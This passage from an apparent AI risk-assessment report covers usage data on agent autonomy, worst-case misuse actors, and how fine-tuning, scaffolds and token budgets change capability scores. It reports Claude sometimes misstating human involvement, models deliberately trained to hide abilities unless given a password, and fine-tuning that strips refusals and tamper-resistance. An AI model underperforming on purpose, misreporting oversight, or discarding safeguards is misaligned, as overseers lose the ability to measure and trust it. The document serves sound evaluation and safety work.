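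A provider with many business customers may need to describe more than one typical customer. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* compares the top 10% of firms by AI usage with the middle 10%. Both groups have access to the same models, but the heavy users delegate more work and give agents more tools.

### What the usage data of 2025 and 2026 show

Tool use is common but varies by product and field. Johnston and colleagues found that 60.3% of Codex turns and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns used at least one external tool. Of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index, 20 support the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting models to tools, so their users can add tools that the developer never tested. Software engineering made up nearly half of the 998,481 tool calls that Anthropic sampled from its API, and no other field made up more than a few percent.

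Autonomy depends heavily on the type of product. Staufer and colleagues place browser agents at levels 4 and 5 and chat assistants mostly at levels 1 to 3. Businesses that build on the API also delegate more than people who chat. Anthropic's September 2025 Economic Index report classed 77% of business API use as automation, compared with about half of use on Claude.ai.

The evidence on approvals is less certain. Anthropic's agent study found that 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and that 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Claude judged both from the context of each call. When staff checked a sample, they found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the 73% as an upper limit. The AI Agent Index shows that some coding agents that run in a terminal ask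 for approval before editing files or running commands, while some browser agents ask only before risky steps such as logging in or paying.

Users who auto-approve actions may still be monitoring the work. In Claude Code, new users interrupted about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring and stepping in when needed, but acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A realistic test of an experienced user's setup therefore needs a real or simulated user who can answer questions and interrupt. Without one, the test measures a more autonomous configuration than the one people use.

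Each of the main sources has gaps that affect how far an assessor can rely on it:

| Source | What the data cover | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, agent study | API tool calls and Claude Code sessions, late 2025 to early 2026 | Other providers, how API calls join into sessions, and human review that happens later |
| Anthropic, Economic Index, June 2026 | Chat, Cowork, Claude Code and API traffic that comes directly to Anthropic | Other providers, and the permissions each agent had |
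| Johnston and colleagues | Codex and ChatGPT use by individuals, organisations and OpenAI staff, up to June 2026 | Other providers' tools, and figures on permissions, approvals and filters |
| Staufer and colleagues | Public documents on 30 agents, up to 31 December 2025 | Internal products, coding-only agents, shares of use, and any testing |

Anthropic and OpenAI are describing their own customers' use of agents they sell, and outsiders can't check the underlying logs. The AI Agent Index is independent, but its researchers found no information for 227 of 1,350 entries, and only four of the 30 developers they contacted gave substantive comments. An assessor can use these sources to see which settings vary and by roughly how much, but should use a product's own records to find the share of use under each setting.

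### The developer's internal deployment

Developers use their own models, often before release and for work that no customer does. An agent that helps train the next model may need access to the company's code and computing clusters, and a researcher may work with a helpful-only model. These setups have wider permissions and fewer filters than the public product, so they need their own entry in the inventory even if they make up a tiny share of use.

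By June 2026, Codex produced 99.8% of the output tokens that OpenAI's staff generated across Codex and ChatGPT. Johnston and colleagues found that 28.6% of internal users had run five or more agents at once at some point in a week, and only 10.7% had never run two at once. The median employee who used Codex on 11 June had it working for 2.5 hours, while those at the 99th percentile ran about 71 agent-hours in an average day. One person can't closely watch 71 hours of work in a day, so a test with one attentive supervisor per agent would not represent the heaviest internal use.

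Anthropic reports a similar trend on a smaller scale. From August to December 2025, human interventions per internal Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This is good news about the tool's usefulness, but for a risk assessment it also means that people are catching fewer errors by hand. It is unclear from these figures whether there are fewer errors to catch.

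Neither company's usage study gives figures on which systems its internal agents could reach or which filters were on, though these settings matter most to the risk. The developer has to supply those figures from its own access records. An inventory of OpenAI's public products would also have left out the internal test that led to the Hugging Face compromise.

Internal use may also preview what customers will do later. Johnston and colleagues note that OpenAI's usage in the second half of 2025 looked much like that of outside organisations in mid-2026. They also call OpenAI an unusually favourable environment, with staff who know the models well and no limits on how much they use them. A developer could reasonably test the public product at the level of autonomy it currently uses internally, as a forecast, as long as it doesn't present the result as typical use.

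### Rare uses and changing habits

Even a careful description of typical use can miss dangerous uses. Anthropic judged only 0.8% of the sampled API actions to be irreversible, but that is about 8,000 actions in the sample alone. Its method groups similar actions and leaves out groups with too few actions or customers, partly to protect privacy, so it would leave out an unusual and harmful use by a single customer. The riskiest remaining group involved hidden code for stealing access keys. Anthropic believes that many such cases were safety tests, though it could not tell for certain.

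Sampling more sessions is a slow way to rule out rare harmful uses. If a harmful use occurs in a share p of sessions, a random sample of n sessions contains no example with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this probability to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. So if the shop reads 10,000 random sessions and finds no attack, the true rate could plausibly be up to 3 in 10,000. For a service with a million sessions a day, that would be as many as 300 attacks a day.

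Descriptions of use also go out of date quickly. Between 1 March and 11 June 2026, the share of active Codex users who used skills (saved instructions for a repeated job) rose from 5.4% to 26.6%. Johnston and colleagues estimate that the share of individual users who gave Codex a task that would take a person at least eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. OpenAI's legal and recruiting teams went from generating about 20% of their tokens in Codex to about 75% within a month. General chat use changes more slowly. The ten most common tasks on Claude.ai fell from 24% to 19% of traffic in three months, according to the news site The Decoder.

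Some changes run against the general trend, and others reflect only a change in measurement. The longest Claude Code turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January 2026, possibly because the number of users doubled and the new users worked differently. The marketing news site PPC Land notes that a sharp fall in automation in Anthropic's API data reflected a shift in how workflows are classified. A description of typical use therefore needs a date, a fixed method of measurement, and a stated reason to update it.

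### Stating a range of safe conditions

An assessor can state the conditions under which they judge the system safe, instead of describing what users do on average. Engineers of automated cars call these conditions an operational design domain, and they limit their safety claims to particular roads and weather. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposes extending the idea to AI in general. Khlaaf compares it with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle.

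Her version describes the domain under five headings: the application, the people involved, the routes by which harm could enter or leave the system, the protected characteristics of those affected (such as age or disability), and the assets at stake. For each intended use, assessors go through the headings and list the hazards that arise when the items under them interact. They rate the risk of each hazard, add protections, and repeat until no undesirable risk remains.

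In the notation used earlier, let D be the set of configurations in the domain and τ the highest acceptable risk. The safety claim is then

r(c) ≤ τ for every c in D.

A claim that no configuration in the domain D is dangerous is stricter than a claim about the average weighted by use, because one dangerous configuration makes it false. For the shop's refund assistant, D might cover orders from the past 90 days, refunds up to $50 without approval, and no access to card numbers. If someone connects the assistant to the company's email, the new configuration is outside D, and the old result no longer applies.

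Khlaaf treats estimating probabilities as outside her paper's scope and calls it an open problem. An assessor can therefore use her procedure to organise the search for hazards, but needs another source for the measurements that would establish the inequality. Her headings also predate most of today's agents. They include several roles for a human in the loop but no category for what an agent's tools may do. She encourages users to add categories, and tool permissions are an obvious one.

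Describing use is harder for a model that thousands of other companies build on. Khlaaf wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use, which the shop can manage for four configurations but a model developer can't manage for every customer. Even the system's boundary is hard to define, according to Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, because companies adapt and reuse the same model across sectors, one firm may be both developer and provider, and there is no standard way to list which components depend on which. Problems can then go unnoticed where one company's product connects to another's.

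The usage data confirm that developers often can't see what others have built. Anthropic has no reliable way to connect separate API requests into one agent's session, and it may not know whether a customer's staff review the results afterwards. Staufer and colleagues describe the same difficulty for HubSpot and the businesses that use it. HubSpot can't anticipate every setting in which a business will use its agents, and the business can't inspect how the underlying model behaves.

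The approach can still work if the model developer and the shop divide the job. The developer can state the conditions it tested, such as code that runs only in an isolated environment or a person who approves every payment. The shop can check whether its own system meets those conditions and assess anything that falls outside them. This relies on developers publishing the conditions, and few do so in enough detail. Staufer and colleagues found safety documents specific to the agent, rather than the underlying model, for only four of the 30 agents.

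A developer can enforce a stated domain in its own product by blocking tools or requiring approvals. Customers who build on the API have more freedom, and a contract may be the only thing holding them to the stated conditions. Ziosi and colleagues argue that risk management has to cover foreseeable misuse as well as intended uses. A stated domain offers the least protection against misuse, because criminals have no reason to stay inside it.

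## Defining the worst credible misuse case

Criminals pick whichever configuration suits them, so a misuse assessment needs a reference configuration built around an attacker. An assessor can make the worst case testable by naming an actor, listing the actor's resources, and giving the test team the same resources.

### From an actor to a test setup

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) offers a format for naming the actor in a misuse scenario. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. This template is for arguing that a model is not capable enough to add serious cyber risk. Each scenario in it combines an actor, a way of causing harm and a target. In one example, a person with no technical training uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The model is too dangerous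 if it makes that person as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice, a more skilled class of actor.

The actor's resources then determine the setup:

- Skill determines who operates the model in the test and how good a scaffold they can build.
- Money limits the tokens, the attempts and any further training.
- Time limits how often the testers can revise their approach.
- Access to the weights determines whether they may alter the model and run it outside the developer's filters.
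- Access to data determines what they can fine-tune it on.

For the online shop, the actor might be someone who wants refunds they are not owed and has a customer account, no programming skills, ten free evenings and $100. To match this case, a tester would spend ten evenings typing to the refund assistant from a customer account, with every safeguard that customers face. Testing a fine-tuned model would not measure the risk from this person, who can't get one.

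The most skilled actor does not always produce the highest risk. A state hacking unit may already be able to do most of what a model could help it do, while the same model might let thousands of novices do something new. The right actor to assess also depends on the type of harm. In an OpenAI study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) expect most catastrophic cyber harm to come from advanced attackers who use AI to expand their operations. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology concerns help for novices.

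Goemans and colleagues recommend testing at least the scenarios that need the least sophisticated capabilities. If a model can't enable those, it is unlikely to enable the harder ones. This saves a lot of work when the model is weak. If the model can enable the easier scenarios, the assessor has to test the others too.

### Three actors compared

The budgets and times in this table are illustrations, and an assessor should replace them with figures for the actor in question.

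| | Novice with a chat account | Skilled group with API access | Anyone holding open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | No relevant training | Can build scaffolds and automate attempts | Anything from a beginner to a team as good as a developer's |
| Money | $100 | $50,000 | Up to several million dollars |
| Time | A few weeks | Several months | No end date |
| Access to the model | The finished product, until the developer closes the account | The model on the developer's servers, with fine-tuning if the developer sells it | Complete, with no way for the developer to withdraw it |
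| Data | Public websites | Public data and the group's own collection | Public data and whatever the best-equipped holder has |
| Setup to test | People of similar skill use the product, and a second group works without it | Skilled testers build an agent and spend the group's whole budget | Specialists fine-tune the model and run it with strong tools and no outside filters |

A trial with human participants suits the novice case because the claim being tested is how much further a person gets with the model's help. Goemans and colleagues warn that such trials are expensive and that participants may lack the determination of a real attacker. The case of a skilled group needs a different test, because the group could build an agent that is more capable than any of its members using the model by hand.

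A closed model may also need fine-tuning tests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) notes that several experiments on tampering with safeguards used developers' own fine-tuning services. A developer that sells fine-tuning to API customers gives attackers part of the access that open weights would provide.

Releasing a model's weights makes it available to every kind of actor at once. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) divide these actors into ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and well-resourced actors comparable to an AI developer. Ordinary users can download a copy that a more capable team has altered and published. Tse and colleagues therefore assess an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through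 fine-tuning, even when the likely user lacks that skill. They also set its misuse thresholds at a lower level of measured capability than a closed model's.

### What helpful-only models and fine-tuning add

OpenAI's study shows how refusals can prevent a capability test from measuring what a model knows. On a set of long-form questions about biological threats, the model intended for release scored zero because it refused to answer. After further training, the same model scored above an approximate human expert baseline of 20%.

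A helpful-only model also represents an attacker who gets around the refusals. Wallace and colleagues use a helpful-only version of o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, as a rough upper bound on what such an attacker could get from o3, so the tester doesn't need to find the best jailbreak. The resulting score overstates what a novice gets from the finished product if its refusals hold, and it leaves out anything the attacker could gain from further training.

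Fine-tuning can provide evidence about those gains, and it can also reveal abilities that a model has but does not show. To test how reliably it reveals them, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, deliberately hid abilities in language models. They trained the models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then fine-tuned the locked models without using the password and measured how much performance returned. Because they had hidden the abilities themselves, they knew what score to aim for, which a tester of an ordinary model does not.

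A few good examples often recovered most of the hidden performance. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, one example was often enough, but multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Examples of one kind of problem also unlocked the ability to solve other kinds. When the researchers had only poor examples but could recognise a good answer, they used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. This still recovered most of the ability unless the examples were too poor.

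Fine-tuning fell short when the examples were often wrong or the model couldn't imitate them well, and adding more examples did not solve the problem. When the task was to explain a mistake in code, fine-tuning on reference answers never reached the performance the password unlocked. The experiments also left out gains from tools, scaffolds and training runs large enough to teach new skills.

These results are dated. Most of the locked models had about 7 billion parameters, which is very small by 2026 standards, and they hid their abilities only because the researchers had trained them to. A model that deliberately underperformed might respond differently. The results still suggest that fine-tuning gives the strongest evidence where experts can supply good examples. The evidence is weaker if the model has more knowledge than the experts, or if the attacker has better examples than the tester.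 Goemans and colleagues raise the second possibility for states, which may hold private databases of software flaws.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of an open-weight model

Wallace and colleagues ran their study before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in 2025. Their simulated attacker had technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They assumed this attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch.

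The researchers continued training a near-final version of the model. They made one version that hardly ever refused, then aimed for the highest possible performance in two areas. For biology, they used specialist data and taught the model to use a web browser better. For cybersecurity, they trained it on practice hacking challenges in an isolated environment.

"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" compares its results for gpt-oss with those of o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" threshold, and of three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It uses o3 to assess the absolute level of danger and the open-weight models to help estimate marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond that of models people can already obtain.

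In biology, the fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on one of four internal tests and lower on the rest. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On four tests from the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored at or near the level gpt-oss reached before fine-tuning.

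The extra training made little difference in cybersecurity. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks where an attack took several steps, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not help. Most of its failures came from weak general skills, such as managing time, which it had already practised extensively in training.

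The same attacker therefore gained a lot in one area and almost nothing in the other, so an assessor can't use the gain from fine-tuning in biology as the safety margin for cybersecurity.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached gpt-oss's maximum capability, because their training sets were small and their scaffolds simple. They also didn't fine-tune the rival open-weight models, which understates what those models could do and so overstates the risk that gpt-oss added. Their conclusion that the marginal risk was small therefore still holds on this point, but the worst case for the rival models remains unmeasured.

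METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI had asked for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. A review with those limits can improve a test, but it can't show whether a much longer effort would have changed the result. According to OpenAI's model card, the company's internal Safety Advisory Group also reviewed the testing.

### How the study has aged

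OpenAI could not have reversed this release if the estimate had turned out to be wrong. Casper and colleagues report that gpt-oss-120b was downloaded over 3 million times a month from one website. Safeguards inside the weights offer little protection. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed tamper-resistance techniques.

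The study found that filtering some hazardous biology out of OpenAI's training data had no clear effect on the model's biology scores. But Casper and colleagues later cited other experiments in which filtering greatly reduced a model's knowledge of biological risks, and concluded that the details of the filter may matter. A developer who relies on filtering should therefore fine-tune its own filtered model rather than assume that either result applies to that model.

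The comparison models have also aged. A release that adds little to the models of 2025 could be compared with stronger models in 2026, and the next release with stronger ones still. Ten releases that each score 3 points above the previous best would add 30 points, though none would look like a large step. Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk for this reason, and Tse and colleagues want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

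Developers can also limit who gets a model before they publish its weights. Tse and colleagues describe the staged release of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test the model, then broadened access and offered an API, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.AI co-wrote the framework, so this is partly the company's account of its own conduct. Each stage gives access to different actors, so each needs its own worst credible configuration.

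### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Attackers often use their budget to make more attempts. By the earlier formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k, an attack that succeeds on 2% of tries has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries. The chance passes 50% at 35 tries and 95% at 149.

The calculation assumes that every try has the same chance of success and that earlier tries don't affect later ones. Suppose a test contains 50 tasks, and the model always solves one and never solves the other 49. Its average success rate is 2%, but after 100 tries at each task it has still solved only one of the 50. The assessor can avoid this overestimate by calculating the chance of at least one success for each task and then averaging across the tasks.

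Attempts at one task can also fail for the same reason. Wallace and colleagues allow for this with the formula

1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where p is the success rate per attempt, k is the number of attempts, and α describes how strongly they are correlated. When α is 1, the attempts are independent. At 0.5, a hundred attempts are worth only ten independent ones, and the chance of success falls from 87% to about 18%. After fitting the formula to their results, the researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75% on professional hacking challenges. They call this a naive estimate.

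The target may not allow that many attempts. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, distinguish targets that an attacker can reset or copy from those that remember what has happened. A program on the attacker's own computer is the same at every attempt, whereas a login page may lock the account after several failures. If each failure has a probability q of ending the attack, the chance of ever succeeding is

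p / (p + (1 − p)q).

With p at 2% and q at 10%, that is about 17%, however many attempts the attacker can pay for.

Repeated attempts can also succeed more often than independence would predict, because people learn from their mistakes. Wei and colleagues found that an agent that revised its instructions after each failure did better than one that just tried again. They gave their attacker eight hours on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, for under $36. In a single attempt, an agent built on an open-weight model had solved 58% of 36 challenges from a competition for high school students. The best use of the budget improved this by more than 40%, to at least 81% if the gain is relative to the baseline. Part of that gain came from making several attempts instead of one, which a real attacker could also do.

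The attacker must also be able to recognise a success. In hacking, success is usually obvious because the attacker gains access, but a wrong answer about a laboratory method can look just like a right one. When Wallace and colleagues had their model answer biology questions many times and chose the most common answer, its scores did not improve.

### When to stop testing

Testers could always try one more technique, so they need a rule for stopping. They can match the actor's effort, exceed it, or do less and leave a safety margin.

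Matching elicitation effort to an actor's resources follows most directly from naming the actor. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy of scaling elicitation up to the resources of the relevant actors. The review scores this part of the policy at 75% and recommends more detail on those resources. Without that detail, outsiders cannot check whether the effort matched them.

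Matching one actor can still underestimate the danger when many actors are trying. Suppose 50 groups each have a 5% chance of finding a technique that makes the model dangerous. If they work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%.

A test team with the resources of one group has only a 5% chance of finding the technique. If another group finds and publishes it, everyone can use it. This is a strong argument for developers who release weights to put more effort into testing than any single actor would, because they can't withdraw the weights once someone finds the technique.

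*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, considers putting more effort into elicitation than a threat actor would, after adjusting for the quality of that effort. It says this is probably too conservative and a poor use of effort, and leaves open how much elicitation is appropriate. That judgement makes sense for a novice with a chat account, since the developer can close the account and retest the product when a new technique appears, but it is less convincing for open weights.

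Sometimes testers can't match the actor, for instance because a state has private data. Goemans and colleagues would then use conservative thresholds, so that an attacker could improve the model somewhat without making it dangerous. The DeepMind paper describes margins measured in training compute or in months, which give a developer time to prepare protections before its models reach the threshold. Less testing takes fewer resources but requires a larger margin.

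Whichever rule they choose, testers have to decide when further work on a technique is no longer worthwhile. Goemans and colleagues recommend revising the prompts, scaffold and fine-tuning until no spurious failures remain and more work brings diminishing returns. A spurious failure is one caused by the setup, such as an answer in the wrong format. Wei and colleagues suggest that testers increase the number of attempts and steps until the score levels off, and show that it has. They list earlier tests that stopped at 10, 12 or 30 attempts.

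The three rules work best together. If the developer can revoke an attacker's access, testers can match the stated budget and repeat the test when prices or techniques change. For open weights, they should exceed the effort they expect from any single actor and add a margin for undiscovered techniques.

### Whether the worst case describes anyone

A critic could object that no real attacker resembles the one in these tests. OpenAI's simulated attacker has the company's own training methods, specialist data and millions of dollars, and wants to cause mass harm. If one malicious actor in ten had the expertise, and the same were true of the money, data and patience, multiplying these fractions would leave one in 10,000 with all four. Bengio and colleagues observe that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards from an open-weight model. Tse and colleagues add that even running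 the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise. On this view, a developer that plans for an attacker who doesn't exist may withhold a useful model from millions of people.

The multiplication assumes that the four traits are unrelated, but they tend to occur together, since an organisation that can spend millions on computing can usually also hire experts and collect data. The traits also don't have to belong to one actor, because someone with no skill can download a copy of the model that a capable team has altered.

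A pessimistic test is useful even if no real attacker matches its assumptions. If the model stays below the threshold when the attacker has every advantage, weaker attackers are unlikely to do better, and the assessor doesn't have to decide which of them exist. If the model crosses the threshold, that result alone doesn't show that any real attacker could do the same. The assessor should then remove the advantages one at a time, for example by cutting the budget to a tenth or replacing the specialist data with public data. If the result depends on a single advantage, the assessor can investigate who has it, which is easier than investigating whether anyone matches the whole imaginary attacker.

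Some combinations are contradictory and don't belong in a test of the worst credible case. For example, a novice with a chat account can't use a state's private data or fine-tune a closed model whose developer doesn't sell that service.

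## Choosing the scaffold, tools and computing budget for capability tests

After specifying an attacker's skill, money and access, a test team still has to choose a scaffold, a set of tools and a computing budget for a capability test. In some experiments, changing one of these settings nearly doubled a score, and in others it made almost no difference.

### How a scaffold changes the score

Every language model has a context window, which is the most text it can process at once. A long hacking task can fill it, because many commands print pages of output. Some scaffolds then drop the oldest messages, a method called rolling truncation. Others use compaction, which replaces older messages with a summary. If an agent finds a password in its first hour, truncation will eventually remove it, whereas compaction keeps it if the summary includes it.

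A scaffold may also save state, which is information that carries over from one step to the next, such as notes, files, a list of finished steps, and the private reasoning that many models write before each action. If the scaffold doesn't save that reasoning, the model can see its earlier actions but has to work out again why it took them.

Retries deal with temporary failures, such as a request that times out. Suppose a task has 100 steps and each has a 1% chance of such a failure. If any failure ends the run, only 0.99^100 ≈ 37% of runs reach the last step. If the scaffold retries each failed step once, and failures are independent, 0.9999^100 ≈ 99% of runs with the same model do.

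Results on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, show how much saved state and compaction can matter. The benchmark scores a model's efficiency relative to people's. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced truncation with compaction. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI gives a score only for the two changes together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

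OpenAI had an interest in this finding, since the low scores belonged to its own model. But ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, later found a large effect with GPT-6 Astra. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the standard scaffold, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% on the same games with a "provider adapter", which preserves the reasoning and uses compaction. These two scores come from different reasoning settings, but at the maximum setting the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%.

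Compaction also matters in tests of hacking ability. These tests often use a cyber range, a simulated network in which an agent has to chain several attack steps together. *GPT-5.5*, OpenAI's report on the model's tests and safeguards, says the model performs better on the company's cyber ranges with compaction than without it, though its text doesn't state the size of the gain. It also says the model passed 14 of 15 scenarios, where one success in 16 trials counts as a pass, but doesn't give separate results with and without compaction.

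Tests of an earlier model show how leaving out compaction might change a conclusion. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* describes tests in which that model could use up to ten context windows. The model passed all four of the cyber-range scenarios that OpenAI had also given to GPT-5, which had failed them all. Irregular, an outside security company, tested the same model without making full use of compaction because it had too little time to experiment with it. Irregular found the model similar to GPT-5 or slightly weaker. The model solved 9 of 17 medium challenges and none of the 6 hard ones, while GPT-5 solved 11 medium challenges and 1 hard one. The two teams used different challenges, so compaction may not explain the whole disagreement. Still, a reader with only Irregular's results could have concluded that the model added no cyber risk beyond GPT-5's.

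### Two tests of Claude Code that seem to disagree

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. The team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that compares agents across many tests, built a shared scaffold for it called CORE-Agent. Nicholas Carlini then submitted a scaffold that uses Claude Code. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* gives these scores for four Claude models:

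| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

Opus 4.1 was the best of the four with CORE-Agent and the worst with Claude Code. However, *CORE-Bench Hard*, the official results page, lists only one run for each setup, and the percentages are out of 45 tasks. Opus 4.1's drop is therefore only four tasks and could be chance. Opus 4.5's gain of 16 tasks is much harder to attribute to chance. Claude Code was also cheaper for Opus 4.5, at about $87 for the whole test instead of $169.

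Opus 4.5's final score was 95%, but the last 17 points came from corrections to the grading. Quoting a rise from 42% to 95% would overstate the scaffold's effect.

The leaderboard team suggests two explanations for the gain but doesn't know which is right. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones.

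METR found no such gain from Claude Code. Its usual scaffolds are ReAct, a simple loop, and Triframe, which uses separate model calls to give advice, propose actions and rate them before each step. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares ReAct with Claude Code for Opus 4.5, and Triframe with Codex for GPT-5. METR bootstrapped the results, repeatedly drawing random samples from them to see how far chance could explain the differences. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so it may have been slightly worse, but neither difference was statistically significant.

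The two findings are compatible even though both involve Opus 4.5 and Claude Code. On CORE-Bench, Claude Code replaced a scaffold that seems to have held Opus 4.5 back, while METR's ReAct scaffold may already have been good enough for METR's tasks. This explanation is likely but not certain, because the tasks also differed. METR's comparison could also have missed a moderate effect. Someone from METR agrees, in a reply to the LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR*, that the confidence intervals on its time horizons are large.

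A test team can read failed runs to get some idea of whether its scaffold is limiting the agent. If the agent repeats work it has already done, or loses a password it found earlier, a better scaffold will probably help. If it has all the information it needs and still chooses the wrong attack, the scaffold is less likely to be the problem.

### How budget affects the result

The gain of up to 59% in AISI's test came from raising the budget on a cyber range from 10 million to 100 million tokens. OpenAI cites the figure without stating whether it is relative or in percentage points. From a starting score of 20%, a relative gain of 59% would give about 32%, while a gain of 59 points would give 79%. A relative gain is the more natural reading because AISI plots the average number of steps that each model completes in a 32-step attack, but the figure needs checking before anyone uses it in a calculation.

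Some of AISI's curves are also less certain at high token budgets. For example, AISI ran Opus 4.5 an average of 15 times with up to 10 million tokens but only 5 times with up to 100 million.

Other hacking tests show similar gains. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research in which GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its token budget rose from 2 million to 10 million. In AISI's tests of GPT-5.5, performance on narrower hacking tasks kept improving up to the limit of 50 million tokens.

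More tokens don't always help, however. METR raised Opus 4.5's budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens, but its preliminary estimate of the model's time horizon barely changed. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that substantially larger budgets produced almost no improvement for one model on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, even though the model had reached its token limit in about 81% of the tasks it failed. The model may have been spending its tokens unproductively.

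A curve that is still rising gives only a lower bound on capability. Let C(b) be the best score that anyone could achieve with a budget of at most b. C(b) can't fall as b grows, because someone with more money can leave it unspent. If B is the largest budget tested and m is the true success rate in that test, then

C(b) ≥ C(B) ≥ m for every b > B.

This inequality sets no upper limit on C(b). Suppose a model scores 20% with 10 million tokens and 35% with 100 million. With a billion tokens it might score 36% or 50%, and these two results are consistent with either.

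Testing up to the attacker's full budget can require very large runs, because attackers may be able to afford an attempt that uses 100 million tokens. At the leaderboard's price for Opus 4.5 of $5 per million input tokens, such an attempt would cost at least $500, before any discount for text the model has already processed. The skilled group with $50,000 in the earlier table of attackers could pay for up to a hundred of these attempts.

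The test team doesn't need separate runs for every point on the curve. METR ran agents with a large budget and, for each smaller budget, counted a run as a failure if it hadn't finished within that many tokens. This saves money but can understate performance at small budgets. METR's agents could see how many tokens they had left, and an agent with millions remaining has little reason to submit an answer early. A few runs with a small budget would show how far off the simulated curve is.

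The effect of extra computing also depends on the scaffold. ARC Prize tested Astra at six reasoning settings, which determine how much the model reasons before it acts. The table gives the score and the total cost for each:

| Reasoning setting | Standard scaffold | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
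| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

With the adapter, the model scored 96.7% on the lowest reasoning setting, although the standard results alone might suggest that it needs a lot of reasoning to solve these games. The maximum setting was the cheapest in both scaffolds, so cost is also a misleading guide to effort. A report should therefore give the tokens and money spent as well as the name of the setting.

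### Choosing the tools

The evidence on individual tools is weaker, because the available comparisons also differ in other ways. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that both novices and technical users found its harder hacking challenges very difficult, even with eight hours and the leading chatbots of August 2025. People with no cyber expertise can now solve all of them with AI agents, which can run commands instead of just suggesting them. Running commands probably helps a great deal, but the agents also use newer models, so it's unclear from the study how much of the gain comes from the tools.

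ARC Prize also tested Astra in a scaffold that let it write and run code. The model made its own tools for each game, including a maze solver and a program that predicted patrol movements. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because its human players had no way to run code.

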